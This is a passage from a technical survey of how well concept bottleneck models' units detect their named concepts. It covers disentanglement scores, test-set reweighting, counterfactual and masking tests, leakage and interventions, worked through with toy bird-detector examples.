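In *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, Wang and Jordan (2021) had arrived at the same idea from a theory of causes. Their independence-of-support score is this distance after rescaling each unit to run from 0 to 1. Because the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of units, Roth and colleagues instead add up the distances for all pairs of units, which is 6,216 pairs for 112 units.

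The faithful bird detector has a distance of 0, because all four combinations of wings and tail occur. The substitute's units output only (0, 0) or (1, 1). The missing combination (1, 0) is at distance 1 from both, so the substitute has a distance of 1. Whitened units have a distance of 0.35 after rescaling, so the distance also detects the mixing that whitening introduces.

It does less well on the other two detectors. The hidden-copy detector has a distance of only 0.07 because its extra information lies in small differences between activations, and shrinking those differences would bring the distance arbitrarily close to zero. The biased detector scores 0.

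Factorised support has worked quite well as a training objective for models trained without labels. Roth and colleagues added the pairwise distance to the loss of a standard variational autoencoder and measured DCI disentanglement on uncorrelated test images. On 3dshapes, the median rose from 70.7 to 91.2 when the training factors were independent, and from 38.0 to 63.5 when one factor was correlated with all the others. On dSprites with one correlated pair, it rose from 9.5 to 19.7, which is still low. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) also reports that such an objective helped recover correlated hidden variables whose support factorised.

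The assumption fails for many concept sets. A bird cannot be both small and medium-sized, so perfect units for these two concepts never output (1, 1). The nearest combinations that do occur, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are at distance 1, the same as for the substitute. CUB has many such pairs. Perfect units still satisfy the conditional definition for these pairs, because a unit that equals its label adds no information beyond that label.

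A single mistake can hide the problem. If the size units output (1, 1) for one image in 10,000, the distance drops to 0, so a detector with an error scores better than a perfect one. The substitute would also score 0 if its units disagreed on two images, once in each direction, even though its tail unit would still be detecting wings.

Small samples cause the opposite error. When wings and tails agree in 98% of images, a batch of 64 lacks at least one of the two unusual combinations 78% of the time, and the faithful detector then also has a distance of 1.

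Replacing the yes-or-no size concepts with a single concept that takes several values avoids this difficulty. Size and wing colour could then have a factorised support, even though "small" and "medium" cannot. This would not help with combinations that are possible in nature but absent from the dataset. For those, the distance does not show whether the problem lies in the units or the data.

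## Tests that change the input or rebalance the data

Suppose every bird in a dataset has either black wings and a black tail or pale wings and a pale tail. The faithful detector outputs (1, 1) for the dark birds and (0, 0) for the pale ones. The substitute detector, whose tail unit detects wings, gives the same outputs. Any score computed only from outputs and labels must therefore be the same for both detectors. This applies to MIG, OIS, ICL, minimality and any future score of this kind. Collecting more birds of the same two kinds doesn't help distinguish the detectors.

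Raman and colleagues give the example of a fruit dataset with cherries but no strawberries, in which "red fruit" and "circular fruit" always occur together. A strawberry would separate the two concepts, just as a black-winged bird with a pale tail would separate the two detectors. A researcher has to find or make such an image to run the test.

### Reweighting the test set

If the unusual birds are rare but present, a researcher can give them more weight. The weight that makes two concepts independent is

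$$w(c_1,c_2)=\frac{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}{p(c_1,c_2)}.$$

In the bird example, each of the four combinations would occur 25% of the time if wings and tails were independent. Each of the two common combinations occurs 40% of the time, so those images get a weight of $0.25/0.4=0.625$. Each of the two rare combinations occurs 10% of the time, so those images get a weight of $0.25/0.1=2.5$.

| Unit | Accuracy | Accuracy after reweighting | Accuracy where wings and tail differ |
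|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, tail | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hidden-copy, tail | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Substitute, tail | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| Biased, wings | 92% | 87.5% | 80% |

The substitute's tail unit falls to chance. Accuracy still doesn't reveal the hidden-copy detector, but the older disentanglement scores become more useful because the reweighted labels share no information. For instance, the faithful detector's MIG rises from 0.722 to 1.

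Reweighting also reveals the biased detector's dependence on tails, which ICL missed. On the reweighted data, the biased detector agrees with the tail label in 57.5% of images, compared with 50% for the wing label.

Reweighting makes the result less precise. A weighted sample is about as precise as a smaller unweighted sample of size $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. For two balanced concepts that agree with probability $a$, this size is $4a(1-a)$ times that of the actual sample. At 80% agreement it is 64% of the actual size. At 98% agreement it is about 8%, so 1,000 weighted test images give about the same precision as 78 unweighted ones, and the result depends mostly on the 20 birds whose wings and tail differ. At 100% agreement the weight for such birds is undefined because it requires dividing by zero.

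Reweighting also makes labelling errors matter much more. Suppose wings and tails agree in 98% of birds and annotators mislabel a random 1% of tails. Among the images whose wing and tail labels differ, about a third are then ordinary birds with a wrong tail label, so a perfect tail detector would score only 67% on this group. Reweighting would lower its overall accuracy from 99% to about 83%. Researchers should therefore check the labels of the rare images by hand before drawing conclusions from them.

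Full reweighting is impossible with many concepts. CUB's 112 concepts have $2^{112}$ possible combinations, but the training set contains at most 200. A researcher can balance one pair at a time, but this leaves the other correlations in place. For example, if every bird's belly matched its tail, a tail unit that detected bellies would get a perfect score even after the researcher balanced wings against tails.

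### Fixing one factor and varying the rest

A researcher who can generate images can create unusual birds instead of searching for them. Two older disentanglement scores take this approach by fixing one factor, letting the others vary, and checking whether the fixed factor can be identified from how the units behave.

Higgins and colleagues published the older score in 2017 with the β-VAE, a kind of variational autoencoder. For each unit, the score averages the absolute difference in activation over many pairs of images that share the value of one factor. A linear classifier then predicts the shared factor from these averages, and its accuracy is the score. The version in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* computes each average from two batches of 64 images.

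Kim and Mnih (2018) show in *Disentangling by Factorising* that this score can be perfect even when a model has learned all the factors but one. The classifier can identify the missing factor when the units for all the other factors vary. One of their models had units for horizontal position, vertical position and scale, but none for orientation, and still scored 100%.

The substitute detector gets a perfect score in the same way. Neither of its units varies when the wings are fixed, and both vary when the tail is fixed, so the classifier can identify the fixed concept every time even though no unit detects tails.

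Kim and Mnih's replacement, usually called the FactorVAE score, has four steps:

- Fix one factor at a random value and generate a batch of images in which the others vary.
- Divide each unit's activations by their standard deviation over the whole dataset.
- Find the unit with the lowest variance in the batch.
- Repeat this many times, and assign each unit to the factor that was most often fixed when that unit had the lowest variance. The score is how often this assignment names the right factor.

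This score identifies the substitute detector. The detector's two units always vary equally, so comparing them doesn't reveal which concept was fixed, and the detector scores at the chance level of 50%.

The score doesn't catch the hidden-copy detector. With black wings fixed and tails varying, the wing unit alternates between 0.95 and 1.00, which is only 0.3% of its normal variance. The tail unit alternates between 0.05 and 1.00 and keeps 99.7% of its variance. The wing unit therefore always has the lower variance, and the score is 100%. Because the score depends only on which unit varies least, it would still be 100% if the hidden information were quite conspicuous, for example if both units' four values were 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.

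*Relevance Factor VAE* (2019) reverses the test by varying one factor and looking for the unit that varies most. The hidden-copy detector also passes this test, because changing the tail changes the tail unit much more than the wing unit.

Zhang and Sugiyama found similar failures using artificial encoders. One encoder that violated their definition of modularity scored 1.00 on both the β-VAE and FactorVAE metrics. They propose measuring how far a unit moves while its own factor is fixed. One version adds up the largest such movement of each unit and reports $e^{-q}$, where $q$ is the sum. The faithful detector scores 1, the hidden-copy detector 0.90 and the substitute 0.37.

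Kim and Mnih acknowledge that their definition of disentanglement doesn't allow for correlated factors. But drawing the images from correlated data lowers the faithful detector's score surprisingly little as long as every batch contains some unusual birds. At 80% agreement, a batch of 64 almost always does. At 98% agreement, 27% of batches contain none. In those batches, fixing the wings also fixes the tail, so neither unit varies. The faithful detector's overall score falls to about 86%, and at 100% agreement it would be 50%, the same as the substitute's.

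### The interventional robustness score

Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, measure the worst effect that other factors can have on a unit. Let $m(c_i)$ be the unit's average activation when someone sets concept $i$ and lets the others vary as usual. Let $m(c_i,c_{-i})$ be its average when someone sets all the concepts, and $m$ its average when nobody sets any. The interventional robustness score (IRS) is

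$$\mathrm{IRS}_i=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_{c_i}\big[\max_{c_{-i}}|m(c_i)-m(c_i,c_{-i})|\big]}{\max_{c}|m-m(c)|}.$$

The numerator is the largest shift that the other concepts can cause while concept $i$ stays the same. The denominator is the largest shift possible when everything can change. A score of 1 means the other concepts have no effect on the unit's average output.

For an autoencoder, Suter and colleagues assign each unit to the factor for which it scores highest. In a CBM, each unit is already paired with a concept and should be scored against that concept. Otherwise, the substitute's tail unit would score 1 as a wing detector.

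| Detector | β-VAE score | FactorVAE score | IRS (unit 1, unit 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 100% | 100% | 1, 1 |
| Hidden-copy | 100% | 100% | 0.95, 0.95 |
| Substitute | 100% | 50% | 1, 0 |
| Biased | 100% | 100% | 0.83, 1 |

Of the three, only IRS separates the faithful detector from all the others. However, it measures the size of a change, and a small change can carry a lot of information. The hidden-copy detector's wing unit scores 0.95 even though it reveals the tail completely, while the biased detector's wing unit scores 0.83 and reveals very little about the tail.

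Suter and colleagues tested IRS on 50 units from five autoencoders. One unit ranked in the top 18% by DCI's feature importance and in the top third by modularity, but in the bottom 4% by IRS. It was very informative about an object's scale, but changing the object's position or orientation could also change the unit's value considerably. Scores that consider one unit-factor pair at a time did not detect this because the separate effects were noisy and partly cumulative.

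The score can also be estimated from correlated data. The average for black-winged birds should reflect what would happen if someone set the wings and left the tails alone, so half of the tails should be black, but in the dataset 80% are. Suter and colleagues correct for this by weighting the images. In the bird example, an unusual bird counts four times as much as a common one, as in the reweighted test set. Without the correction, the substitute's tail unit would score −0.6, below the supposed minimum of 0.

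The correction assumes that the concepts are correlated only because they share causes, such as the species. This assumption is plausible for wing and tail colour. It doesn't work for "small" and "medium-sized" unless a researcher treats size as a single factor with several values.

The correction also needs examples of every relevant combination, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts. Suter and colleagues write that the estimate usually works well for sets of one to three factors. The maximum in the formula covers only combinations that occur in the data, so a unit could score 1 simply because the dataset lacks a bird photograph that would have lowered its score.

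### Generated and edited images

These tests are easiest when a program draws the images. dSprites and 3dshapes contain every combination of their factors. The robots benchmark of Skirzyński and colleagues has 7,680 robots built from nine binary body parts, some of which come in several subtypes, and lets the experimenter choose how often each robot appears. An experimenter could train a CBM on robots whose feet and hands nearly always match, then test it on a set where all 512 combinations of the nine parts appear equally often. Because only the mix of combinations would change and not the drawing style, a drop in accuracy would be much easier to interpret than with photographs.

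For natural photographs, researchers can generate new images or edit existing ones. A counterfactual image test changes a tail in a photograph from black to pale, keeps everything else the same, and compares the activations before and after. The tail unit's activation should change, but the wing unit's should not. A concept intervention instead replaces a value in the bottleneck and leaves the image unchanged.

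Editing adds its own errors. If an edit fails to produce the new tail attribute, a unit that detects that attribute correctly will appear not to respond. Human annotators reached 94.0% accuracy on *SUB*, so up to about 6 percentage points of a model's errors might come from the generated images.

An edit can also change more than the intended concept. An image generator trained on photographs in which wings and tails match may darken the wings when someone asks for a black tail. If it did so in 10% of images, a perfect wing unit would appear to depend on tails in those images. The generator has probably learned the strongest correlations best, and those are the ones that most need testing.

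Finally, the network may respond to traces left by the editing tool. A useful control is to run the same tool on the same region without changing the concept, for example by replacing a black tail with another black tail. If the wing unit changes in 12% of the real edits and 9% of the control edits, tail colour accounts for only about 3 percentage points. The control doesn't correct for accidental changes to the wings, so someone would have to check the images for those.

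### Changing regions of the image

Many concepts belong to a particular part of the image, so another approach is to change the rest of the image and see whether the prediction changes. Raman and colleagues call the smallest set of pixels that fully determines a concept its local region. They use three measures of whether a unit relies on anything else:

- Locality leakage is the largest change in a unit's activation that any alteration outside its region can produce. An optimisation procedure searches for the most damaging alteration.
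- Locality intervention is the largest difference between a unit's activation on one image and its activation on any other image in the dataset with the same label for that concept.
- Locality masking covers part of the image with a uniform colour. Covering the concept's own region should change its activation a lot, and covering the region of another concept should change it very little.

Locality intervention uses only unaltered images, so it can't detect a substitute when the concepts always agree. It is also very sensitive to ordinary mistakes. For a hard unit, one wrong "yes" and one wrong "no" in the whole dataset are enough to give the worst possible value.

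The first experiments used synthetic images with one, two, four or eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The shapes were independent, so the shape at one position could not help a network predict the shape at another. All the models reached perfect concept and task accuracy, but their locality leakage was at least 0.4, and above 0.9 for every model with seven layers. Depth seemed to matter more than the number of parameters in these convolutional networks, but small fully connected networks did not show this pattern.

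Changes to the training didn't eliminate leakage. Training for 30 or more passes through the data gave perfect concept accuracy but a leakage of at least 0.9. Strong weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced leakage to 0.5 but lowered accuracy. Training on deliberately altered images left leakage between 0.6 and 0.9.

These figures are for the worst possible alteration, to which neural networks are well known to be vulnerable. They don't measure how much a network uses the wrong region of an ordinary image. The masking results in the table differ. ProbCBM is a model that represents each concept by a normally distributed vector, and COCO is a set of images of everyday scenes with objects as concepts.

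| Dataset and model | Locality leakage | Change when masking own region | Change when masking another region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, ordinary CBM | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Synthetic, concept embedding model | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Synthetic, ProbCBM | 0.635 | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| COCO, ordinary CBM | – | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CUB, ordinary CBM | – | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB, concept embedding model | – | 0.035 | 0.034 |
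| CUB, ProbCBM | – | 0.008 | 0.007 |

On the synthetic images, the ordinary CBM has the worst possible leakage, but it responds mainly to masks on the right region. The two newer models leak less but respond almost as much to masks on the wrong object as to masks on the right one. Raman and colleagues recommend the newer models partly because they leak less, but the masking results on this dataset favor the ordinary CBM.

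On CUB, covering a body part changes the predictions about that part hardly any more than covering a different part does. In one example, covering a bird's tail did not change the predicted tail colour. This fits the idea that the networks identify the species and predict its attributes from that. ProbCBM's predictions hardly change under any mask, so its small numbers aren't evidence that it uses the right part of the image.

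The masks were black, which could be a problem for a concept such as "black tail", but masks in the average colour of the training images gave similar results. The averages are probably also low because most of the 112 attributes are absent from any given bird, and a unit that outputs "absent" may well keep doing so when its region is covered. Raman and colleagues therefore looked separately at tail predictions with at least 75% confidence. Even large masks did not change these predictions much.

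More varied training data improved one measure, locality intervention. Raman and colleagues trained models on 25% to 100% of the available concept combinations, and locality intervention fell as the share rose. With half of the combinations, it was 0.06 on the synthetic images with eight objects and 0.14 on CUB and COCO.

OIS and NIS did not distinguish between models with high and low locality leakage. On the synthetic images with two objects, OIS stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 and NIS between 0.41 and 0.47 for models of every depth, although their locality leakage varied widely. The impurity scores were not necessarily wrong, because the models predicted the concepts perfectly on unaltered images and so had little impurity to detect there. The differences between the models appeared only on altered images, as with the two bird detectors when wings and tails always match.

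Region tests also miss some errors. Two concepts can share a region, such as the colour and the pattern of a bird's breast, and a unit that confuses them will still depend on the correct region. If a concept depends on the whole image, nothing lies outside its region, so every unit passes.

### When using context is legitimate

The concept loss rewards a unit for using the wings to predict features of a hidden tail. Raman and colleagues suggest that hidden parts in CUB's photographs may be one reason networks learn to predict tail colour from the chest. They still count any reliance on other regions as a defect, because the prediction then no longer shows what the model detected.

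Masking a concept's own region can't show whether a unit uses context only when the concept is hidden. The calibrated tail unit from the earlier example outputs 0.8 or 0.2 when the tail is hidden. If masking the tail has the same effect, the activation changes by 0.2 for common birds and 0.8 for unusual ones, or 0.32 on average. At 98% agreement, the average change is only 0.04. The substitute's tail unit doesn't change, so the two units are hard to tell apart when the correlation is strong.

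Covering the wings while the tail is visible is a better test. The calibrated unit shouldn't change, because the tail is still in view, but the substitute's tail unit should, because it relies only on the wings. Birds with black wings and a visible pale tail are another check, because a unit that uses context only when necessary will still classify their tails correctly. Covering a different part changed the CUB models' outputs almost as much as covering the part the concept describes, which suggests that the models used context even when it wasn't necessary.

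Even the calibrated unit is acceptable only if the correlation will hold for new birds and nobody treats the unit's activation as a description of the tail. CUB's annotators could mark an attribute as "not visible", so a researcher could report results separately for photographs with that mark.

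## What the scores predict about interventions, and whether all leakage is bad

Most label-relative scores penalize any information beyond the label. But a model with too few concepts may need such information to be accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, and sorts the usual objections into claims about interventions, interpretation and safety.

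### The case against leakage

Leakage can undermine interventions because the label predictor may come to depend on extra information in a concept's activation, which disappears when someone overwrites that activation. Parisini and colleagues illustrate this with a task whose answer is "yes" if at least one of two concepts is present. They compared a hard CBM with two soft ones, trained with $\lambda=1$ and $\lambda=0.01$. At $\lambda=0.01$, the first unit's activations resembled the answer more than the first concept. Correcting concepts steadily improved the hard model, while the models with more leakage did worse. On larger datasets, CTL and ICL also correlated with the accuracy lost after full correction.

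The objection about interpretation concerns what a person can learn from the activations. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. If the tumour-grade unit encodes signs of spread, a doctor who checks the grade won't see them. A doctor who corrects the grade may also change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

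The safety objection is that leaked information may be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Debole and colleagues give the example of a "young" unit that encodes the name of a basketball team visible in the photograph, which helps the model predict that the person is male. Parisini and colleagues cite work in which leakage made backdoor attacks easier, where an attacker plants a hidden trigger that changes the model's predictions.

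### When leakage counts as benign

Espinosa Zarlenga's reply starts from incomplete concept sets. If two species have the same labels for every listed concept, a model that uses only those labels can't tell them apart. To distinguish them, a model needs other information from the image, and the question is whether it can use that information and still respond properly to corrections.

The proposed definition splits the representation of each concept into two parts. The first part, $\bar c_i$, is what a correction changes, and the second, $r_i$, is a residual that the correction leaves alone. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold approximately:

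$$I(y;r\mid c)\approx I(y;x\mid c),$$

$$I(y;\bar c_i\mid r_i,\hat c_{-i})\approx I(y;c_i\mid c_{-i}).$$

The first condition, sufficiency, means the residuals together contain all the information the image gives about the answer beyond the concept labels. The second, localisation, means the part a person can correct still matters as much to the answer as the concept itself does.

Suppose there are four equally common species, two with black wings and two with pale wings, and wing colour is the only concept. If the residual stores one bit that distinguishes the two species with the same wing colour, sufficiency and localisation both hold, because wing colour and the residual each supply one of the two bits needed to identify the species. If the residual instead stores the species itself, sufficiency still holds but localisation fails, because wing colour adds no information once the residual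 is known. Correcting the wing colour might then have no effect on the predicted label.

Sufficiency conflicts with Makonnen and colleagues' measure, because the residuals should supply as much as possible of the information that the measure counts as leakage. A model with ideal benign leakage would therefore get the worst possible score on that measure.

### Training for a response to corrections

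Espinosa Zarlenga proposes adding a loss that measures task errors after every concept has been corrected:

$$L_{\mathrm{int}}=\mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x\mid c)),\,y\big)\big],$$

where $g(x\mid c)$ is the bottleneck with the true concept values inserted. If the bottleneck then consists of the true labels and the residuals, the lowest cross-entropy loss that any label predictor can reach is

$$H(y\mid c,r)=H(y\mid c)-I(y;r\mid c).$$

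The first term on the right depends only on the data, so the encoder can lower the loss only by raising $I(y;r\mid c)$, which is what sufficiency requires.

The loss doesn't guarantee localisation. In the four-species example, both kinds of residual let the label predictor predict the species perfectly after a correction, so both reach a loss of zero. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that training will favour the one-bit residual because neural networks tend to learn simpler solutions first, and using the wing value provided is simpler than encoding the same information again. Experiments support this hypothesis, but it isn't part of the proof.

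The loss $L_{\mathrm{int}}$ also can't make leakage benign in an ordinary soft CBM. Each concept unit there is a single number, so a correction erases any leaked information, and $L_{\mathrm{int}}$ only trains the label predictor on true concept labels, as independent training does. Leakage can be benign only if the model has vector units or an extra channel, where leaked information can remain after a correction.

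The main experiments used 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. Joint logit CBMs and concept embedding models trained without practice interventions hardly improved when their concepts were corrected. Neither did a hybrid CBM, which passes 500 unlabelled activations to the label predictor alongside the concept units. Adding $L_{\mathrm{int}}$ made all three respond to corrections. For the concept embedding model, it lengthened training by only about 10%.

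Before any corrections, the hybrid model trained with $L_{\mathrm{int}}$ classified species with 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained soft CBM. Their mean concept AUCs were almost the same, at 0.937 and 0.939.

Missing concepts probably explain less of that 26-point gap than the argument implies. Parisini and colleagues' label predictor reached 83.6% on the true labels of what appears to be the same 22 concepts, higher than the hybrid's accuracy. Much of the independent model's shortfall must therefore come from errors in its concept predictions or from its linear label predictor. Better concept detection might recover much of it without any leakage.

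Espinosa Zarlenga repeated the experiments on four other concept sets, with broadly similar results. One was a version of AwA2 with only 9 of its 85 concepts. Before any corrections, $L_{\mathrm{int}}$ made jointly trained soft CBMs more accurate than the independent model on this set, but their accuracy fell as corrections overwrote the leaked information. Another was SUN, which has 717 kinds of scene and only about 20 photographs of each, so he switched off a random 75% of the extra channel's activations at each training step to keep it from memorising the training photographs.

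### Does the model still reason from the concepts?

To answer the objection about interpretation, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the weights in the linear label predictors. For each species, he listed the five bottleneck activations with the largest weights. On average, the hybrid's list had 4.31 entries in common with the independent model's, almost as many as for two independent models with different random seeds (4.45). Without $L_{\mathrm{int}}$, the overlap was only 2.01.

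This shows that the hybrid model gives the named concepts large weights, but not that they determine most of its answers. The 500 unlabelled activations could have a large combined effect even if each had a small weight. They are also unconstrained, so the network could make one of them ten times larger and its weight ten times smaller without changing any prediction. A more direct test would replace these activations with their averages and measure how much accuracy falls.

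A hard CBM with 22 concepts can't fully explain why a bird belongs to its species, but its prediction, right or wrong, follows entirely from 22 values that a person can read. The hybrid's prediction also depends on 500 unnamed numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga confuses explaining the species with explaining the prediction when he argues that, if concepts are missing, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. As he says, a partial explanation may still be useful, and many users would accept one in exchange for higher accuracy, though a doctor who has to justify a treatment might not.

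### What a good response to corrections shows

The substitute detector responds perfectly to corrections, although its tail unit detects wings. Suppose the task is to predict whether the wings and tail are both black, and the label predictor was trained on true labels. Before any correction, the model is wrong only about birds with black wings and a pale tail, so its accuracy is 90%. Correcting the tail raises accuracy to 100%. Since the label predictor makes no errors on true values, the intervention score $S_{\mathrm{int}}$ is 0, which is ideal.

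In a hard or soft CBM, the encoder doesn't affect the answer once every concept has been corrected. Accuracy at that point shows only how the label predictor uses the values a person inserts, not what the units detect when nobody intervenes.

One of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments supports this distinction. He trained an ordinary network with $L_{\mathrm{int}}$ and no concept loss, treating 22 of its neurons as concept units. The network learned to respond to corrections, and the neurons predicted their assigned concepts with a mean AUC of 0.81. He takes this as a sign of localisation, and the AUC is high for neurons that were never trained to predict concepts. But in the bird example, a tail unit that detects only wings predicts tails with an AUC of 0.80, so the mean of 0.81 could come partly from units that detect correlated concepts.

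Parisini and colleagues similarly argue that a poor response to corrections always indicates leakage, while a good response doesn't rule it out. The second claim is well supported, but the first is too strong, because a label predictor trained only on uncertain activations may also respond poorly to the extreme values used in corrections.

### Shortcuts and new conditions

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concerns about shortcuts are legitimate but sets them aside because any neural network can learn shortcuts and a large literature already studies them. He also acknowledges evidence that leakage can make interventions much less effective when new data differ from the training data.

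Even without these problems, the case for benign leakage would have a gap, because sufficiency does not distinguish good evidence from bad. The residuals are supposed to contain everything in the image that helps predict the answer in the training data. If each species in the training photographs had its own background, the background would count towards sufficiency just as much as an unlisted feature of the beak, and the loss would reward the encoder for storing either.

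A hard CBM can also learn shortcuts, as the substitute detector does, but each shortcut has to pass through a named concept, so comparing the concept's predictions with its labels on unusual birds can reveal it. This test isn't possible for a shortcut in an unlabelled channel, which has no concept label. Leakage that counts as benign on the training data may therefore become harmful on new photographs, and checking the two conditions in the definition would not reveal this in advance.

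### Concept embedding models

Concept embedding models are the hardest case to judge. They respond well to corrections even with few concepts, and they are among Espinosa Zarlenga's main examples of useful leakage, but Parisini and colleagues consider them potentially unsuitable for high-risk uses.

The concept loss applies only to the probability that mixes each unit's "present" and "absent" vectors, so the vectors can contain much other information. Parisini and colleagues found that task accuracy rose with the information the vectors contained about the answer, but was unrelated to concept accuracy. They also cite an earlier result that the models kept nearly the same accuracy on CUB after losing up to 90% of their concepts. The named concepts evidently contribute little to these models' accuracy when nobody intervenes.

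The vectors gain information about other concepts under stronger concept supervision, and this could undermine localisation. If the wing vector also encodes that the tail is black, that information remains after someone corrects the tail to pale. The label predictor then receives two contradictory values for the tail, and the correction has less effect than it should. Neither study measured localisation directly, so it isn't clear how often this happens.

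The two sides agree that these models respond to corrections because training randomly replaces some predicted concepts with their true values. They disagree about what the models learn from it. Espinosa Zarlenga describes this replacement as an approximate form of $L_{\mathrm{int}}$ that encourages benign leakage. Parisini and colleagues suspect that alignment leakage, the extra task information in whichever vector matches the true label, helps explain the good results. They found more of it when interventions during training were frequent and concept supervision was strong.

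Alignment leakage could arise in two ways, and a positive alignment score is compatible with either. In the first, the network predicts the species and stores that prediction in whichever vector it predicts a correction will select. The correction would then help even though the concept itself plays no part. In the second, the "black tail" vector stores the network's best prediction of the species assuming that the tail is black, and the "pale tail" vector does the same for a pale tail. For a black-tailed bird, the "black tail" vector would be more informative. A person should use the fact that the tail is black in the same way.

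Changing the tail colour in the photograph could help distinguish these two explanations. If each vector holds a guess conditional on a particular tail colour, both vectors should stay much the same. If the network is storing the species name in the vector that a correction is likely to select, the edit should move that information from one vector to the other.

### Correlation as knowledge

Some models explicitly use correlations between concepts, so that correcting one concept also updates others. Suppose a photograph is too dark to show the colour of a bird's wings or tail clearly, and a person who saw the bird reports that its wings were black. An ordinary CBM changes the wing value but leaves the probability of a black tail at 0.5. That probability should rise to 0.8, because the tail matches the wings in 80% of birds.

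Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues introduced the stochastic CBM in 2024 to make such updates. For each image, the network predicts a joint normal distribution over all the concept logits, with a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. When a person corrects the wings, the model changes the tail's expected logit to

$$\mu_{\text{tail}}+\frac{\Sigma_{\text{tail},\text{wings}}}{\Sigma_{\text{wings},\text{wings}}}\,(\eta_{\text{wings}}-\mu_{\text{wings}}),$$

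where $\eta_{\text{wings}}$ is the corrected wing logit. If the covariance is zero, the tail doesn't change. They report that interventions become more effective as a result, since each correction also improves the predictions for related concepts.

The update can also make a correct prediction wrong. Suppose the tail is clearly pale, and the model gives a black tail a logit of −2, or a probability of 12%. The model's logit for black wings is −1, and the correction raises it to 3. If the two logits have equal variance and a correlation of 0.6, the tail's logit rises by 2.4 to 0.4, and the probability of a black tail becomes 60%. The model now predicts the more common combination of black wings and a black tail. One version of the stochastic CBM uses the same covariance for every image and can make this error. Another predicts the covariance from the image, so it can learn to predict a weaker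 correlation when the tail is clearly visible.

In the energy-based CBM, which Xu, Qin and colleagues also introduced in 2024, networks assign an energy to each combination of image, concepts and answer, with a low energy for combinations that fit together well. After a correction, the model holds the corrected concept fixed and searches for the values of the other concepts and the answer that give the lowest total energy. Correcting the breast color to yellow, for example, makes a yellow belly more likely. Corrections can still reduce accuracy, as they did in the robots benchmark.

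A measure that requires independent units would penalise the correlations that make these updates possible. It would give a better score to a stochastic CBM with zero covariance, in which correcting the wings does not change the predictions for the tail. OIS and ICL need not penalise correlations that are also present in the labels.

These scores should use the activations from before any correction. After the wings are corrected in the dark photographs, the tail activation is 0.8 for black wings and 0.2 for pale ones, so the wing colour can be read from it exactly. ICL would then be 0.722, the same as for the substitute detector. Unlike that detector, the stochastic CBM infers the tail from the wings through a stated rule, and a person who can see the tail can override the inference.

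Parisini and colleagues expect models that learn the true relationships between concepts to have less interconcept leakage, but they warn that this doesn't prevent leakage about the task. If the label predictor receives sampled values that haven't been rounded to 0 or 1, and the encoder was trained before or together with the predictor, those values can still contain extra information about the label.

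### Concepts labelled by vision-language models

Debole and colleagues published a comparison of an ordinary CBM with models trained on labels from vision-language models in 2025, and an extended journal version in 2026. They used 3dshapes with 42 concepts, CelebA with 39 and CUB with 112, and gave every model the same list of concepts. They measured concept AUC, DCI disentanglement, a version of OIS and their LEAK score.

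The generated labels varied widely in quality. Grounding DINO's labels on CUB had an average precision of 97% and a recall of 90%, but its precision on 3dshapes was only 18%. CLIP did best on 3dshapes, with a precision of 32% and a recall of 30%. Debole and colleagues suspect that the dataset's computer-generated images differ too much from the photographs these systems learned from.

The table compares the ordinary CBM with a label-free CBM, which learns from CLIP's similarity scores, and a guided CBM, which learns from Grounding DINO's labels.

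| Dataset and model | Task F1 | Concept AUC | DCI disentanglement | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3dshapes, ordinary | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 3dshapes, label-free | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 3dshapes, guided | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| CelebA, ordinary | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| CelebA, label-free | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| CelebA, guided | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| CUB, ordinary | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
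| CUB, label-free | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| CUB, guided | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

On all three datasets, the label-free CBM did about as well at the task as the ordinary CBM, although it predicted the concepts far less accurately. Good task performance is therefore no evidence that the units detect the concepts they are named after.

The AUC column is puzzling, because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and most of the models that learned from generated labels scored well below that. The values look more like areas under a precision–recall curve, where guessing scores about the concept's frequency. Every 3dshapes image has exactly 5 of the 42 concepts, so guessing would score about 0.12 on average. If so, the label-free CBM's 0.31 is poor but better than guessing.

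In the journal version of the study, which analysed 75 trained models, the rank correlation of concept AUC was 0.86 with disentanglement and −0.76 with OIS, so models with more accurate concepts usually scored better on both. Yet the abstracts of both versions state that concept accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated. That claim fits leakage better, since Debole and colleagues found no correlation between LEAK and either disentanglement or OIS.

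The evidence for these correlations is much weaker than the tiny reported p-values suggest, because the 75 models are 15 combinations of model and dataset, each trained five times with nearly identical results. Also, the original OIS compares the AUCs of separate probes, but the study's version compares the importance matrices used for DCI, which makes some agreement between OIS and disentanglement likely from the start.

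LEAK rose with task F1 (rank correlation 0.64 overall and 0.97 on CUB). Debole and colleagues conclude that models can improve their answers by using leaked information. Part of the correlation comes from how LEAK is calculated, since it tends to be low when a model's answers are poor.

Fixing the concept list probably made the models look less accurate than in their original papers, which used between 370 and more than 2,000 concepts for CUB. But a longer list doesn't necessarily contain more meaningful concepts. Language models wrote those lists, and one entry for identifying birds in photographs was a "loud, rasping voice", which a photograph can't show.
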